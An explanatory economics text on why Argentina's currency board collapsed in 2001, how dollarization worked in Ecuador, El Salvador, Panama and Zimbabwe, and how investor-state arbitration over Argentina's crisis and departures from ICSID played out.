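Two economy ministers resigned in March 2001, and President Fernando de la Rúa brought back Cavallo. Over the next nine months Cavallo dismantled much of the system he had introduced but kept the official exchange rate at one to one.

In April he asked Congress to peg the peso to an equal mix of dollars and euros once the euro had risen to one dollar. The new peg would have suited Argentina's trade better, but proposing it showed savers that the one-to-one rule could change. That month the government also forced out the central bank's president, Pedro Pou, whom investors regarded as a strict guardian of the currency.

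Another change in April removed the limit on creating pesos without dollars. The central bank could hold up to one-third of its reserves in government bonds, and the bonds it accepted when lending to commercial banks had counted toward that limit. Under its new charter they no longer counted, so it could lend the banks as many pesos as it liked. This lending never exceeded the old limit, but people now knew that it could.

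The government was also running out of lenders. In April it pressed the banks into buying $2 billion of its bonds and let them use the bonds to meet up to 18 percent of their liquidity requirement. This left the banks with less cash to meet a run and more to lose if the government defaulted, undoing some of the previous six years' work.

In June the government introduced export subsidies and import duties that amounted to a devaluation for trade alone. Savers had reason to wonder whether their deposits would be devalued next. In July, when the government could borrow only at very high interest rates, it promised to run no deficit. It cut federal wages and contracts by 13 percent, but could not extend the cut to provincial employees.

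The provinces had found another way to pay people. Buenos Aires province issued small-denomination bonds called patacones, which passed from hand to hand like banknotes. Other provinces did the same, and the federal government issued its own version, the lecop. People accepted them largely because they could use them to pay taxes at face value, and they never traded at a discount of more than 10 percent. Economists call such paper *quasi-money*. De la Torre and colleagues give these figures, in millions of pesos:

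| | December 2001 | March 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lecops | 1,039 | 2,543 |
| Buenos Aires patacones | 822 | 1,591 |
| Other provinces' bonds | 805 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,666 | 5,134 |
| Total relative to pesos in circulation | 26.2% | 37.5% |

The Convertibility Law restricted the central bank's power to create pesos, but governments that needed money evaded the restriction on a large scale by issuing substitutes. De la Torre and colleagues argue that these governments would probably have done the same if Argentina had replaced the peso with the dollar, because they would still have had deficits and no one to lend them the money to cover them.

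### The run

Depositors had been leaving since early in the year. De la Torre and colleagues examined the 50 largest banks, which held 98 percent of private deposits, and found that 47 lost deposits between December 2000 and November 2001. On average, these banks lost 34 percent of their peso checking and savings deposits, while their dollar checking and savings deposits grew by about 25 percent. People first moved from pesos into dollars, and from the summer onward they increasingly took money out of the banks.

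This pattern suggests that depositors were fleeing the peso rather than badly managed banks. In 1997–1999, banks with more capital and fewer bad loans tended to attract more peso deposits, but in 2000 and 2001 these differences no longer had a clear effect. The statistical tests leave most of the variation between banks unexplained, so the count of 47 banks out of 50 is probably better evidence. Even a sound bank was in danger, because a devaluation would have left many of its customers unable to repay their dollar loans.

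At the start of December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week per account. Argentines called this the *corralito*, or little fence, because they could move money between accounts but not out of the banking system. Within days the IMF announced that it could not complete the review required for its next payment. Riots broke out, and de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. Argentina had five presidents in two weeks, one of whom defaulted on the foreign debt. The last of them, Eduardo Duhalde, ended convertibility on 6 January 2002.

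### Who paid for the exit

The government first devalued the peso by about 40 percent and then let it float. To protect people who owed dollars, it converted their bank loans into pesos at the old rate of one to one, but it converted dollar deposits at 1.4 pesos to the dollar. A $100 loan became 100 pesos, worth about $29 at the end of 2002, and a $100 deposit became 140 pesos, worth about $41. The government adjusted both amounts for inflation, though it later exempted some of the loans.

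A bank with $100 in deposits and $100 in loans now owed its depositors 140 pesos but could collect only 100 from its borrowers. The government promised to cover the banks' losses with new bonds, at an estimated cost of 14.6 billion pesos. Savers, banks and future taxpayers thus paid for much of the relief to borrowers.

Before the devaluation, the main reason to believe that no government would devalue was that doing so would ruin people with dollar debts. When the government did devalue, it prevented much of that ruin by converting the debts into pesos. A government that can repeal a currency law can usually also rewrite the private contracts that deter repeal, so domestic contracts are a weaker barrier to exit than they appear. Argentina could not rewrite contracts under foreign law. It also converted utilities' dollar tariffs into pesos, and the utilities' foreign owners later brought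 arbitration claims.

The economy still suffered badly. Output fell by 11 percent in 2002, unemployment rose above 20 percent, and the banks almost stopped lending. Michael Mussa, a former research director of the IMF, said in a 2005 discussion that output had regained its 1998 peak earlier that year (*Argentina's Economic Recovery*, Center for Economic and Policy Research, 2008). Recovery therefore took about three years from the bottom of the slump, but Argentina had lost seven years of growth.

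De la Torre and colleagues think a less destructive exit was possible. Argentines saved in dollars but made everyday purchases in pesos, and for most of the 1990s less than 10 percent of the money in checking accounts was in dollars. The government could have left all existing savings and loans in dollars and merged the pesos and quasi-monies into a new floating currency for wages and purchases. This would have respected people's contracts and given them less reason to withdraw their deposits, while letting wages fall relative to the dollar. Borrowers who earned the new currency would still have suffered.

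In October 2001, the economist Ricardo Hausmann proposed that Argentina convert its dollar contracts into inflation-adjusted pesos and then float the peso, which is fairly close to what it did. De la Torre and colleagues consider this the worst option, because anyone who saw it coming would have withdrawn their dollars first. Their own plan has a similar weakness, since the best time to carry it out was before the crisis, when visible preparations to leave the currency board could have started the run the government was trying to avoid.

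### The argument over causes

In *Argentina and the Fund*, Mussa mainly blames the persistent failure of Argentina's federal and provincial governments to control their budgets. Public debt rose from 28 percent of GDP in 1992 to 41 percent in 1998, although the economy was growing fast and the government was selling state-owned companies. The official deficits understated the problem because the government also took on old liabilities between 1993 and 1999, including court-ordered pension payments. These added an average of more than 2 percent of GDP to the debt each year. Provinces relied on federal taxes for much of their revenue, so their politicians got credit for spending without being blamed for the taxes that funded it. With less debt, Argentina could have borrowed to get through the recession.

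Argentina's debt was not especially large. Its public debt was 36.5 percent of GDP in 1998, against 51 percent in Brazil, which devalued the next year without defaulting. Calvo, Izquierdo and Talvi (2003), in *Sudden Stops, the Real Exchange Rate, and Fiscal Sustainability*, attribute the difference to Brazil owing much more of its debt in its own currency. They calculated that a 50 percent real depreciation, meaning a fall in the price of domestic goods relative to traded ones, would raise Brazil's debt to only 58 percent of GDP. It would raise Argentina's to 51 percent, an increase of almost two-fifths.

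In their account the crisis began with a *sudden stop*, a large and unexpected halt in foreign lending, after Russia's default. A country that imports more than it exports must then cut its spending on traded goods. In 1998 Argentina's exports, after payments on its foreign debt, covered only 66 percent of its imports, so it would have had to cut that spending by 34 percent. Chile's covered 81 percent, so it would have had to cut by 19 percent.

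People who can afford fewer traded goods also spend less on things like rent and haircuts. The prices of these things have to fall relative to traded goods until people buy as much of them as before. Calvo and colleagues estimate that Argentina needed a real depreciation of 46 percent and Chile 32 percent, but they warn that the figures are useful mainly for ranking countries. Chile let its currency fall and achieved a real depreciation of about 45 percent against the dollar by 2001, while Argentina, with its peg, achieved only about 14 percent.

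On this view, Argentina's budget looked manageable in 1998 only because nobody had accounted for the coming depreciation. If the government had also taken over companies' dollar debts, it would have needed to permanently raise its budget surplus before interest by more than 3 percent of GDP. Political groups then fought over who would pay, and investment stopped while they did. The theory explains well why the trouble began when it did and hit several countries at once, but it explains the later stages less well. De la Torre and colleagues cite evidence that Argentina lost less foreign capital in 1999 than other Latin American countries did, and that the sharp outflow of 2000 and 2001 had mainly domestic causes.

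Hanke and Schuler (2002) argue in *What went wrong in Argentina?* that Argentina never had a currency board, contrary to the usual view that one failed there. An orthodox board keeps its foreign reserves at or just above 100 percent of the money it issues, and never lends to banks or the government. Argentina's central bank did lend to banks, and in 2001 its true foreign reserves ranged from 193 percent of its monetary liabilities in February to 82 percent at the end of the year. Its claims on the government grew from about 20 to 50 percent of its assets that year. Schuler later surveyed the writings of 100 prominent US economists and found that 91 of the 94 who discussed the question had called the system a currency board.

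Hanke and Schuler also deny that the peso was overvalued. In the decade before the collapse, Argentina's exports fell only in 1999, and they grew in 2001 while the rest of the economy shrank. Hanke and Schuler blame the tax increases of 2000 and 2001 for deepening the recession and Cavallo's tampering for destroying confidence. They had warned as early as 1991 that the system was an unstable mixture, which counts in their favour, though Schuler acknowledges that he is not an impartial observer.

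Their argument explains the panic of 2001 better than it explains the recession, which began in 1998 while the original rules were still in force. Rising exports are also weak evidence against overvaluation, because exports made up only about 9 percent of GDP and companies that cannot sell at home have good reason to sell abroad. A strict board would not have protected the banks, because it backs only the cash and reserves it has issued, and Argentines held several times as much in bank deposits. It also would not have stopped people from borrowing in dollars or provinces from printing patacones.

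Unlike the others, the exit-cost explanation of de la Torre and colleagues accounts for why governments of both main parties kept the peg for three years while the damage grew. It does not by itself explain why Argentina needed to leave. Plausibly, the sudden stop and the strong dollar created the need for a cheaper peso, the debt left the government unable to wait for better times, and the dollar contracts made every government put off the decision. The Independent Evaluation Office also blames a combination of causes, but puts more weight on the conflict between weak budgets and a rigid peg. Economists cannot measure each cause's contribution from a single case.

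### Boards that lasted

Other currency boards survived severe recessions. Estonia set one up in 1992, Lithuania in 1994, and Bulgaria in 1997 after a hyperinflation. All three fixed their currencies to the euro and then adopted it, Estonia in 2011, Lithuania in 2015 and Bulgaria on 1 January 2026. Each converted at the rate its board had maintained, so a Bulgarian with 1,000 leva received about 511 euros. Argentina had no comparable exit under its law, only the hope that the peso would one day be strong enough to need no peg.

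Many Estonians and Lithuanians had borrowed in euros while earning local currency, just as Argentines had borrowed in dollars. In 2009 output fell by about 14 percent in Estonia and 15 percent in Lithuania, more than Argentina lost in any single year, but both governments cut public wages and kept their pegs. They had several advantages over Argentina. Estonia's public debt was below 10 percent of GDP, so its government did not need to take money from the banks. Both countries exported roughly half or more of their output, so by Calvo and colleagues' reasoning they needed a smaller change in relative prices. Swedish parent banks kept funding their Baltic branches. Both governments also had the prospect of joining the euro, which gave them a reason to accept the pain and required them to control their deficits.

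Hong Kong has kept its currency at about 7.80 to the US dollar since 1983 and has no plan to adopt another currency. The peg survived a deep recession and more than five years of falling prices after the Asian crisis of 1997. In August 1998, when speculators were betting against both the currency and the stock market, the government bought about $15 billion of shares to defeat them. An orthodox currency board would never do this, so departing from the textbook rules does not necessarily destroy a peg. Hong Kong's government had almost no debt and paid for the shares from its large reserves, whereas Argentina's government bent its rules because nobody would lend to it any longer.

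## Dollarization in Ecuador, El Salvador and Panama

Argentina could end its peg in a day because Argentines already used pesos, and the government only had to stop promising to exchange each one for a dollar. A country that has abolished its currency has none to devalue, so to leave the dollar its government has to create a new one, convert wages, loans and deposits into it, and get people to accept it when they already hold dollars, which they trust more.

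Savers have good reason to withdraw their deposits as soon as they notice the preparations. A government can convert bank deposits by decree, but not the banknotes in people's pockets. If people expect the new currency to lose 30 percent of its value, someone with $1,000 in the bank can avoid an expected loss of $300 by withdrawing the money first. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone, so the banks could fail before the new notes are ready. Ocampo and Cachanosky (2025), in *Monetary Dynamics under Dollarization*, consider the higher cost of reversal the most important difference between dollarization and other fixed exchange rates, and the reason people find dollarization more credible.

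### Three adoptions

Panama has used the dollar for almost its entire history. It separated from Colombia in 1903, soon after a civil war in which Colombia's paper money had lost nearly all its value. The United States was about to build the canal and wanted Panama to have a stable currency. In 1904 the American and Panamanian governments agreed that the dollar would be legal tender alongside a new Panamanian currency, the balboa, at one to one. Panama's constitution that year banned paper money that people would have to accept. President Arnulfo Arias issued balboa notes in October 1941, but a coup removed him within days and the new government withdrew them. Panama still mints balboa coins but has no central bank.

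El Salvador was not in crisis when it adopted the dollar. Inflation was low, and the exchange rate had been steady at about 8.75 colones to the dollar for years. The Monetary Integration Law, in force from 1 January 2001, made the dollar legal tender at that rate and converted bank accounts and loans into dollars. Savers lost nothing in the conversion, because the official rate was also the market rate. The colón remained legal tender, but the central bank stopped issuing it. The government hoped that removing the risk of devaluation would lower interest rates.

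Ecuadorians' savings in sucres had lost most of their dollar value by the time President Jamil Mahuad announced dollarization on 9 January 2000. Oil prices had collapsed, banks were failing, and the government had frozen many deposits and defaulted on its foreign debt. The sucre had fallen from about 6,800 to the dollar at the start of 1999 to 25,000, the rate Mahuad chose for the conversion, so savings of 10 million sucres had dropped from about $1,470 to $400. Mahuad lost power less than two weeks later, but his successor kept the plan, and it became law in March.

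Ecuador's central bank had enough reserves to buy back the sucres people held and cover the banks' deposits with it, though not all its other debts. Shortly before the announcement, a former general manager of the central bank had warned that Ecuador would need $600 million in banknotes to replace the sucres, and asked who would provide the notes. Ocampo and Cachanosky argue that the former manager misunderstood the problem. The central bank also didn't have to pay everyone at once. A third of the sucres were still in circulation at the June deadline, and the exchange took nine months. Meanwhile, people deposited dollars in the banks, and total deposits rose by 17 percent in 2000.

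Prices took longer to settle. The sucre had fallen so far that Ecuadorian goods were very cheap in dollars, and their prices then caught up. According to Londoño-Espinosa, Reza-Paocarina and colleagues (2022), in *Los efectos macrofiscales de la dolarizacion en Ecuador*, inflation was about 96 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2001, and did not fall below 3 percent until 2004. Savers who had received dollars for their sucres therefore lost purchasing power again.

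### How Ecuador's central bank created dollars

Ecuador kept its central bank, but the March 2000 law barred it from lending to the government or to companies. The law also required the bank's foreign reserves to cover all the small coins it minted and all the deposits that banks held with it. *Central Bank Balance Sheet Expansion in a Dollarized Economy*, an IMF working paper (Erraez and Reynaud, 2022), explains how President Rafael Correa's government got around these limits between 2009 and 2014.

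Ecuador's banks and ministries keep dollar accounts at the central bank. The central bank can't print dollars, but it can lend by adding a sum to one of these accounts. It needs real dollars only when somebody wants cash or has to pay a foreigner. Erraez and Reynaud illustrate this with a simple balance sheet:

| | Foreign reserves | Private banks' deposits | State banks' deposits | Government deposits | Reserves as a share of deposits |
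|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 107% |
| Central bank buys 20 of state banks' bonds | 75 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 83% |
| Central bank lends the government 30 | 75 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 63% |
| Government and state banks spend 50 | 60 | 55 | 20 | 30 | 57% |
| Companies and households import 35 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 36% |

In the fourth step, the government spends 15 abroad on fuel and medicine, which uses up reserves. The other 35 goes to suppliers and staff in Ecuador, so it only moves from public accounts to private banks. In the last step, the private sector spends 35 on imports, which the central bank must also pay for in real dollars. The central bank has in effect exchanged 50 of its reserves for 50 in promises from the government and its banks.

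In 2009, the board of Ecuador's central bank allowed it to buy bonds from state-owned banks. The official purpose was to fund loans to businesses, but the banks used most of the money to buy government debt. This lending peaked at $3 billion in April 2014. A new monetary code that September let the central bank lend to the government directly, and by May 2017 the government owed it close to $7 billion. Central-bank financing of the government peaked at 10 percent of GDP. The central bank's reserves, which had once roughly matched the deposits it held, fell to around 30 percent of them.

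Inflation stayed low throughout because much of the extra money went to imports instead of pushing up prices at home. Anyone judging Ecuador's commitment by its inflation rate would have missed the evasion. The money supply was also a poor guide, since nobody can count the dollars in circulation. Ocampo and Cachanosky note that if an Ecuadorian withdraws $1,000 and spends it on a phone in Miami, the central bank still counts the $1,000 as cash in Ecuador. They cite a study that found the central bank's estimate of cash in circulation about a third too high.

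This kind of evasion has a limit that printing sucres did not, because the central bank eventually runs out of reserves. Erraez and Reynaud calculated how long the reserves would have lasted in each month from 2014 to 2021 if foreign loans to the government had stopped. In 18 of the 96 months, they would have lasted about three months or less. Seven of those 18 months were in 2018, and Ecuador turned to the IMF late that year. The central bank's lending had helped the economy recover from the fall in oil prices that began in 2014, so it served partly as an escape clause. But the government had never limited the lending to emergencies or set an end date.

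A 2021 law prohibited the central bank from financing the government again, directly or through state banks, and the public sector is due to repay the central bank by 2035. The government still ran short of money. *Ecuador* (Jonveaux 2026), a study for the French development agency, describes how the government covered a shortfall in 2023 by running down its deposits at the central bank, leaving about $1.2 billion of bills unpaid and selling bonds, largely to social security funds. Reserves fell from $6.5 billion to $2.7 billion that year.

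Ocampo and Cachanosky conclude that politicians in a country with weak institutions are likely to misuse any central bank that survives dollarization. Closing the bank prevents this misuse but doesn't balance the budget. They note that Panama and El Salvador also lacked fiscal discipline, although neither used a central bank in this way.

### The politics of keeping the dollar

Correa called dollarization "a bad idea", but according to Latin America Reports' *Noboa issues order for Congress to ratify U.S. dollar as sole currency* (2025), he did not try to end it in ten years as president. *Can dollarization constrain a populist leader?* (Cachanosky, Salter and Savanti, 2022) examines how dollarization limited him and describes his failed attempt to launch a national digital currency. The dollar also protected the private sector from some of his decisions. When he defaulted on government debt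 in 2008, interest rates and credit for private borrowers hardly changed.

His party's later behaviour suggests that opposing the dollar loses votes. In early 2025, weeks before a presidential run-off, the party revived a constitutional amendment that would name the dollar as Ecuador's official currency, according to Primicias' *Los correístas, críticos feroces de la dolarización, ahora hablan de protegerla*. One of its politicians had earlier talked of issuing "ecuadólares". On 18 March President Daniel Noboa, who was seeking re-election, issued a decree asking the legislature for a stronger guarantee. His proposed text, quoted in Primicias' *Daniel Noboa ratifica al dólar como única moneda oficial de Ecuador*, would bar the central bank from issuing any other or parallel currency.

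Noboa won, but a decree can't change the law by itself, and in October 2025 a legislator was still proposing an amendment to make the dollar the only official currency. Noboa's wording would cover a digital substitute for the dollar, but not the accounting Correa's government used, because those loans were in dollars. A constitutional guarantee might also be less durable than it sounds, because Ecuador has had twenty constitutions since 1830, and dollarization has already lasted longer than any of the previous nineteen did.

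The system had improved by early 2026. Jonveaux reports that reserves reached $9.7 billion in November 2025 and covered 75 percent of domestic deposits at the central bank, up from less than 30 percent in 2020. This was still short of the full coverage the 2021 law requires. In January 2026 the government sold bonds on international markets for the first time since its 2020 default.

### Did the dollar make Ecuador richer?

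Ecuador's economy grew faster after 2000, but so did the price of oil, its main export. Several studies try to separate the two with the *synthetic control* method. Researchers blend other countries into an artificial one that resembled Ecuador before 2000, and use its later growth as an estimate of how Ecuador would have done with the sucre. Cachanosky, Ocampo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Dollarization Help Ecuador?*, found a large benefit, whereas Londoño-Espinosa and colleagues found a large loss:

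| Study | Comparison country | Ecuador's income per head, relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cachanosky and colleagues, all countries | Nigeria 26%, Paraguay 26%, Mexico 25%, Bolivia 24% | 30% higher in 2014 |
| Cachanosky and colleagues, without Nigeria | Bolivia 65%, Mexico 35% | 20% higher in 2014 |
| Londoño-Espinosa and colleagues | Colombia 71%, Costa Rica 15%, Peru 11%, Paraguay 4% | $1,000 to $2,000 lower from 2004 |

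Cachanosky and colleagues removed Nigeria because its military dictatorship ended in 1999, which could have affected its growth just when Ecuador dollarized. Without Nigeria, the result was no longer statistically significant. The new blend also matched Ecuador less well and was already about 17 percent richer in 1999.

A third estimate falls in between. Vera and Perez (2025), in *Dollarization and Growth*, found that dollarization raised income per head by about 10 percent on average, but that the effect later faded.

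The studies disagree mainly about what would have happened to Ecuador without the dollar. Comparing it with a blend that is mostly Colombia assumes Ecuador would have followed a neighbour with much more stable money, which may be too optimistic for a country that was close to hyperinflation. But Londoño-Espinosa and colleagues also found that Ecuador's inflation after 2003 was at most one percentage point lower than that of a blend of Colombia and Uruguay, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dollarization ended high inflation in Ecuador, but neighbouring countries ended theirs with their own currencies. The growth studies are too sensitive to the choice of comparison countries to settle whether Ecuador gained anything beyond ending high inflation.

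### Panama in 1988

In February 1988, US prosecutors charged Panama's military ruler, General Manuel Noriega, with drug trafficking. President Eric Delvalle tried to dismiss him, but the legislature removed Delvalle instead. The United States still recognized Delvalle as president, so his lawyers could ask US courts to freeze the Panamanian government's accounts at American banks. The US government also stopped shipments of banknotes to Panama and withheld canal payments.

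Panama could not print dollars to keep its banks open, as a country with its own currency could have done. The banks closed in early March and did not resume most of their business until May, with withdrawals still limited. The government paid its employees with small cheques that people passed on as money, much like the bonds that Argentine provinces later issued. Output fell by about 13 percent that year, but Noriega stayed in power until US troops invaded in December 1989.

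Panama had not broken any monetary promise, but the United States used its control of the dollar against it for a purpose unrelated to inflation, and Panama had no quick way to escape. Dollarization is credible because it is hard to reverse, but this also gives the United States power over the countries that use the dollar, just as a treaty that is hard to leave lets the majority mistreat a weak member. Panama kept the dollar after the invasion, and its next government was on good terms with Washington.

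### El Salvador's bitcoin law

In September 2021 El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender alongside the US dollar. Businesses with the necessary technology had to accept it, and people could pay taxes with it. The government offered $30 in bitcoin to anyone who downloaded its payment app, but many people spent the bonus and then stopped using the app. Prices, wages and bank accounts stayed in dollars.

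The law did not let the government finance itself by creating money, because no government can issue bitcoin. But it exposed public money to bitcoin's price swings, which worried the IMF. In January 2025, to secure a $1.4 billion IMF loan, the legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary and ended tax payments in bitcoin. El Salvador retreated from bitcoin easily because few people had come to depend on it, and the dollar's position hardly changed.

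### Zimbabwe's way out

Zimbabwe shows that a government can reverse dollarization. Hyperinflation had destroyed the Zimbabwean dollar by early 2009, when the government allowed people to use US dollars, South African rand and other foreign currencies for all transactions. According to Ocampo and Cachanosky, the government described its suspension of the national currency as temporary. People with savings in the old currency got almost nothing. In 2015 the government paid US$5 for each bank account holding up to 175 quadrillion Zimbabwean dollars.

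Zimbabwe's return to its own currency began much as Ecuador's evasion of dollarization had. The government ran large deficits, and the central bank credited it with electronic dollars that had no real dollars behind them. From 2016 the central bank also issued "bond notes", officially equal in value to US dollars. As real dollars ran short, banks limited withdrawals, and by late 2018 people were paying several electronic dollars for one real one.

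In February 2019 the government declared the electronic dollars and bond notes a separate currency, initially at 2.5 to the US dollar. It converted most existing deposits and debts at one to one. A saver with $1,000 in the bank now had about US$400, and further depreciation cut that to about US$60 by the end of the year. In June the government banned foreign currency for most purchases within the country.

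This avoided most of the obstacles to leaving the dollar. People's accounts already held the new currency under the old name, and one decree rewrote the contracts. Savers could not protect their money by withdrawing it, because the banks had already stopped paying out dollars freely. Dollarization is therefore hard to reverse only while people can still turn their deposits into real dollars. Ecuador's central bank had taken some of the same steps before the government changed its policy.

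Zimbabwe's government had much more trouble getting people to use the new money. It allowed domestic payments in US dollars again in 2020, and in April 2024 it replaced the currency with the ZiG, backed by gold and foreign reserves. The central bank devalued the ZiG by 43 percent within six months. Most transactions were still in US dollars. The government had already extended the dollar's legal use from 2025 to 2030, partly because banks were reluctant to make dollar loans maturing after 2025.

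## Investor-state arbitration and the states that rejected it

Promises to foreign investors suffer from time inconsistency too. Once a company has built a gas pipeline, the government can please voters by holding prices down, and the company will usually keep pumping gas as long as it covers its running costs. Governments sign investment treaties partly to reassure companies that foresee this. The treaties let arbitrators order compensation if the government breaks its promises.

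### How a claim works

Most investment treaties are between two countries. Each government promises to treat the other's investors fairly, to pay for anything it expropriates, and to accept arbitration if an investor complains. The promise to accept arbitration is an open offer to every investor from the partner country, including companies that don't exist yet. According to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, a state that joins it must still give separate written consent to its jurisdiction, in a contract, a domestic law or a treaty.

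An investor can usually file a claim without going to the local courts first. Each side typically appoints one arbitrator, and if the two sides can't agree on a president, ICSID chooses one. The three arbitrators decide whether the treaty covers the dispute, whether the government broke it and how much the government owes. Neither side can appeal, but the loser can ask a new three-member committee to annul the award on narrow grounds, such as the tribunal clearly exceeding its powers or failing to give reasons. If the state doesn't pay, the investor can ask the courts of any ICSID member to collect the money.

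### One crisis, two verdicts

When Argentina privatized its gas industry in 1992, it let the new companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them every six months in line with US producer prices. The American company CMS bought nearly 30 percent of one of them, the pipeline operator TGN. By 2000 Argentina was in recession and its own prices were falling, so increases based on American inflation were hard to defend. The gas companies agreed to postpone the increases, and the regulator then kept the freeze in place. In January 2002 an emergency law abolished the increases and converted the tariffs into pesos at one peso to the dollar, so they soon lost most of their dollar value.

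Foreign investors responded with claims, and Argentina eventually faced almost 60 cases, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Is Argentina Looking for Reconciliation with ISDS* (2016). Its main defence was that the crisis had left it no choice. It relied on Article XI of its treaty with the United States, which exempted measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests, and on customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Those rules excuse a breach only if it was the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and the state had not contributed to the danger.

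CMS and LG&E, another American company with shares in three gas distributors, brought their claims under the same treaty over largely the same measures:

| | CMS | LG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on liability | May 2005 | October 2006 |
| Did Argentina treat the investor unfairly? | Yes | Yes |
| Did necessity excuse it? | No | Yes, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 |
| Damages | $133.2 million | More than $50 million |

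According to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case summary from a sustainable-development institute, the first tribunal reasoned that the crisis was severe but fell short of total economic and social collapse, that other measures might have worked, and that Argentina's own policies had helped to cause the crisis. The LG&E tribunal found that the emergency justified Argentina's conduct while it lasted, and excluded those 17 months from the damages, as ICSID's *Award* (2007) records. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals.

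The difference in damages doesn't measure what the defence was worth, because the companies owned different assets and LG&E's tribunal rejected the company's preferred valuation method. LG&E claimed up to $268 million based on share prices, but the tribunal compensated only for losses the company had actually suffered.

Argentina also argued that gas tariffs had included a premium for the risk of investing there, so LG&E had already received compensation. LG&E replied that by this logic a risky borrower could default freely because its lenders had charged a higher rate. It added that the premium had applied to only a small part of the tariff. In principle, an investor who fully trusted the treaty wouldn't need a premium for the risk that the government would break it. Argentina's regulator included one, which suggests it thought the treaty had not removed that risk.

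Argentina asked a committee to annul the CMS award. In 2007 the committee found that the tribunal had made two manifest errors of law in applying Article XI. It had treated the clause as identical to the customary rule, and had never checked whether Argentina met the clause's own conditions. The committee wrote that a court of appeal would have had to reconsider the award. But the committee had no power to correct legal errors, so Argentina still owed the $133.2 million.

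Three years later, other committees annulled the awards to two more American energy companies, Sempra and Enron, over similar mistakes. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* explains that these committees left open the possibility of annulling an award for a legal error, which the CMS committee had ruled out. Later tribunals did not settle the matter. In August 2025, Law360's *Tribunal Awards $730M To Investor, Rejects Argentina's Economic Crisis Defense* reported a new award on a 23-year-old claim.

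Under the gold standard, everyone could see whether a country was at war. An Argentine minister in January 2002 could not have known whether the treaty's escape clause covered the emergency law, because the answer came years later and depended on who sat on the tribunal. A clause this uncertain is of little use to a government deciding what to do in a crisis, and it leaves investors unsure what the treaty protects.

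### Eight years to collect

When Argentina lost, it did not pay, insisting that the winners first take their awards to Argentine courts, as local creditors would. The winners argued that the ICSID Convention required it to pay without this step. Porzecanski (2016), in *The Origins of Argentina's Litigation and Arbitration Saga, 2002-2016*, writes that Argentina broke with tradition by refusing for so long, and showed how much the system relies on a "gentlemen's agreement" that governments will pay. In 2012 the United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences over the unpaid awards, which put more pressure on it than ICSID could.

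In October 2013 Argentina settled five awards, including the one to CMS. Three of the five winners had already sold their awards to other companies. Argentina's economy ministry set the terms in *Resolución Nº 598/2013* (2013). For every $100 they were owed, including interest, the holders would get government bonds with a face value of no more than $75, and would have to lend Argentina at least $10 more by buying other bonds. They also had to withdraw any complaints they had made to their own governments. The awards totalled $677 million. MercoPress (2013) quotes the ministry as calling the terms "extremely favourable" to Argentina.

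The rest had to wait for a change of government. Mauricio Macri won the presidency in late 2015 after promising to make peace with foreign investors so that Argentina could borrow abroad again. In 2016 his government settled with nearly all the remaining investors and bondholders, and sold $16.5 billion of new bonds to fund the settlements. The arbitrators had decided what Argentina owed, but it paid because it wanted new foreign loans.

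### Governments that signed without reading

The theory of tying hands assumes that a government knows what it is giving up. Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the claim hits*, found that developing countries often ignored the risks of investment treaties until an investor sued them. Governments became less likely to sign new treaties after facing a claim themselves. Poulsen and Aisbett compare this to how people ignore unlikely disasters until they can picture a particular one.

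Pakistan signed the world's first bilateral investment treaty, with West Germany, in 1959 and had about 47 such treaties by 2009. The first claim against it came in 2001, from the Swiss inspection company SGS. Makhdoom Ali Khan, then attorney general, told Poulsen and Vis-Dunbar (*Reflections on Pakistan's investment-treaty program after 50 years*, 2009) that he had to look up ICSID on Google. He learned that officials had regarded the treaties as "a good photo opportunity" for leaders travelling abroad, and he couldn't find records of meaningful negotiations. Yet he thought losing the case could have wiped out Pakistan's foreign reserves. The dispute ended in a settlement that favoured Pakistan, and the government ordered the attorney general's office to review future treaties.

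The drop in new treaties after a claim does not by itself prove that governments had signed carelessly, because a careful government would also have good reason to stop signing if tribunals read treaties more broadly than it expected. Khan's account is stronger evidence, although it covers only one country. If many governments did sign carelessly, their signing was little evidence of how they meant to treat investors. The treaties still bound them, because the outcome of a claim does not depend on whether anyone read the text.

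### Leaving ICSID

Four states have left ICSID by formal notice, which takes effect after six months:

| State | Notice | Exit took effect | Return took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | May 2007 | November 2007 | Not by July 2026 |
| Ecuador | July 2009 | January 2010 | September 2021 |
| Venezuela | January 2012 | July 2012 | Not by July 2026 |
| Honduras | February 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 |

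All four had left-wing governments that were in conflict with foreign investors. Leaving ICSID does not cancel claims investors already filed. The American oil company ConocoPhillips had sued Venezuela in 2007 over its nationalized oil projects, and in 2019 it won about $8.7 billion. Investment treaties also often let investors use other arbitration rules, so a state that leaves ICSID can still face new claims elsewhere.

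Giving notice of withdrawal can prompt investors to file claims sooner. Lawyers disagree about whether an investor who has not yet accepted a treaty's offer of ICSID arbitration can still do so after the state has given notice, so filing early is safer. In the full title of *Honduras Denounces The ICSID Convention* (2024), published when Honduras announced its exit, the law firm Mayer Brown urged investors with potential claims to "quickly analyze their options".

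Honduras left ICSID mainly because of one case. An earlier government had created zones where private developers could write many of their own rules, and an American company built one called Próspera. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind the zones in 2022, after Xiomara Castro became president. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts Próspera's claim at $10.8 billion, more than a quarter of what Honduras produces in a year. *Honduras Denounces The ICSID Convention* (Ambrose, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) counts nine ICSID cases against Honduras in Castro's first two years. The government accused ICSID of mishandling the Próspera case, which continued after Honduras left.

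Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the Convention again on 6 March 2026, and it came back into force for Honduras on 16 August, less than two years after the exit. His government said this would restore "legal security" and attract investment. *Honduras Wins Arbitration Over US$460 Million Claim* (Silva Santos, 2026) reports that Honduras defeated a claim by a Mexican investor in October.

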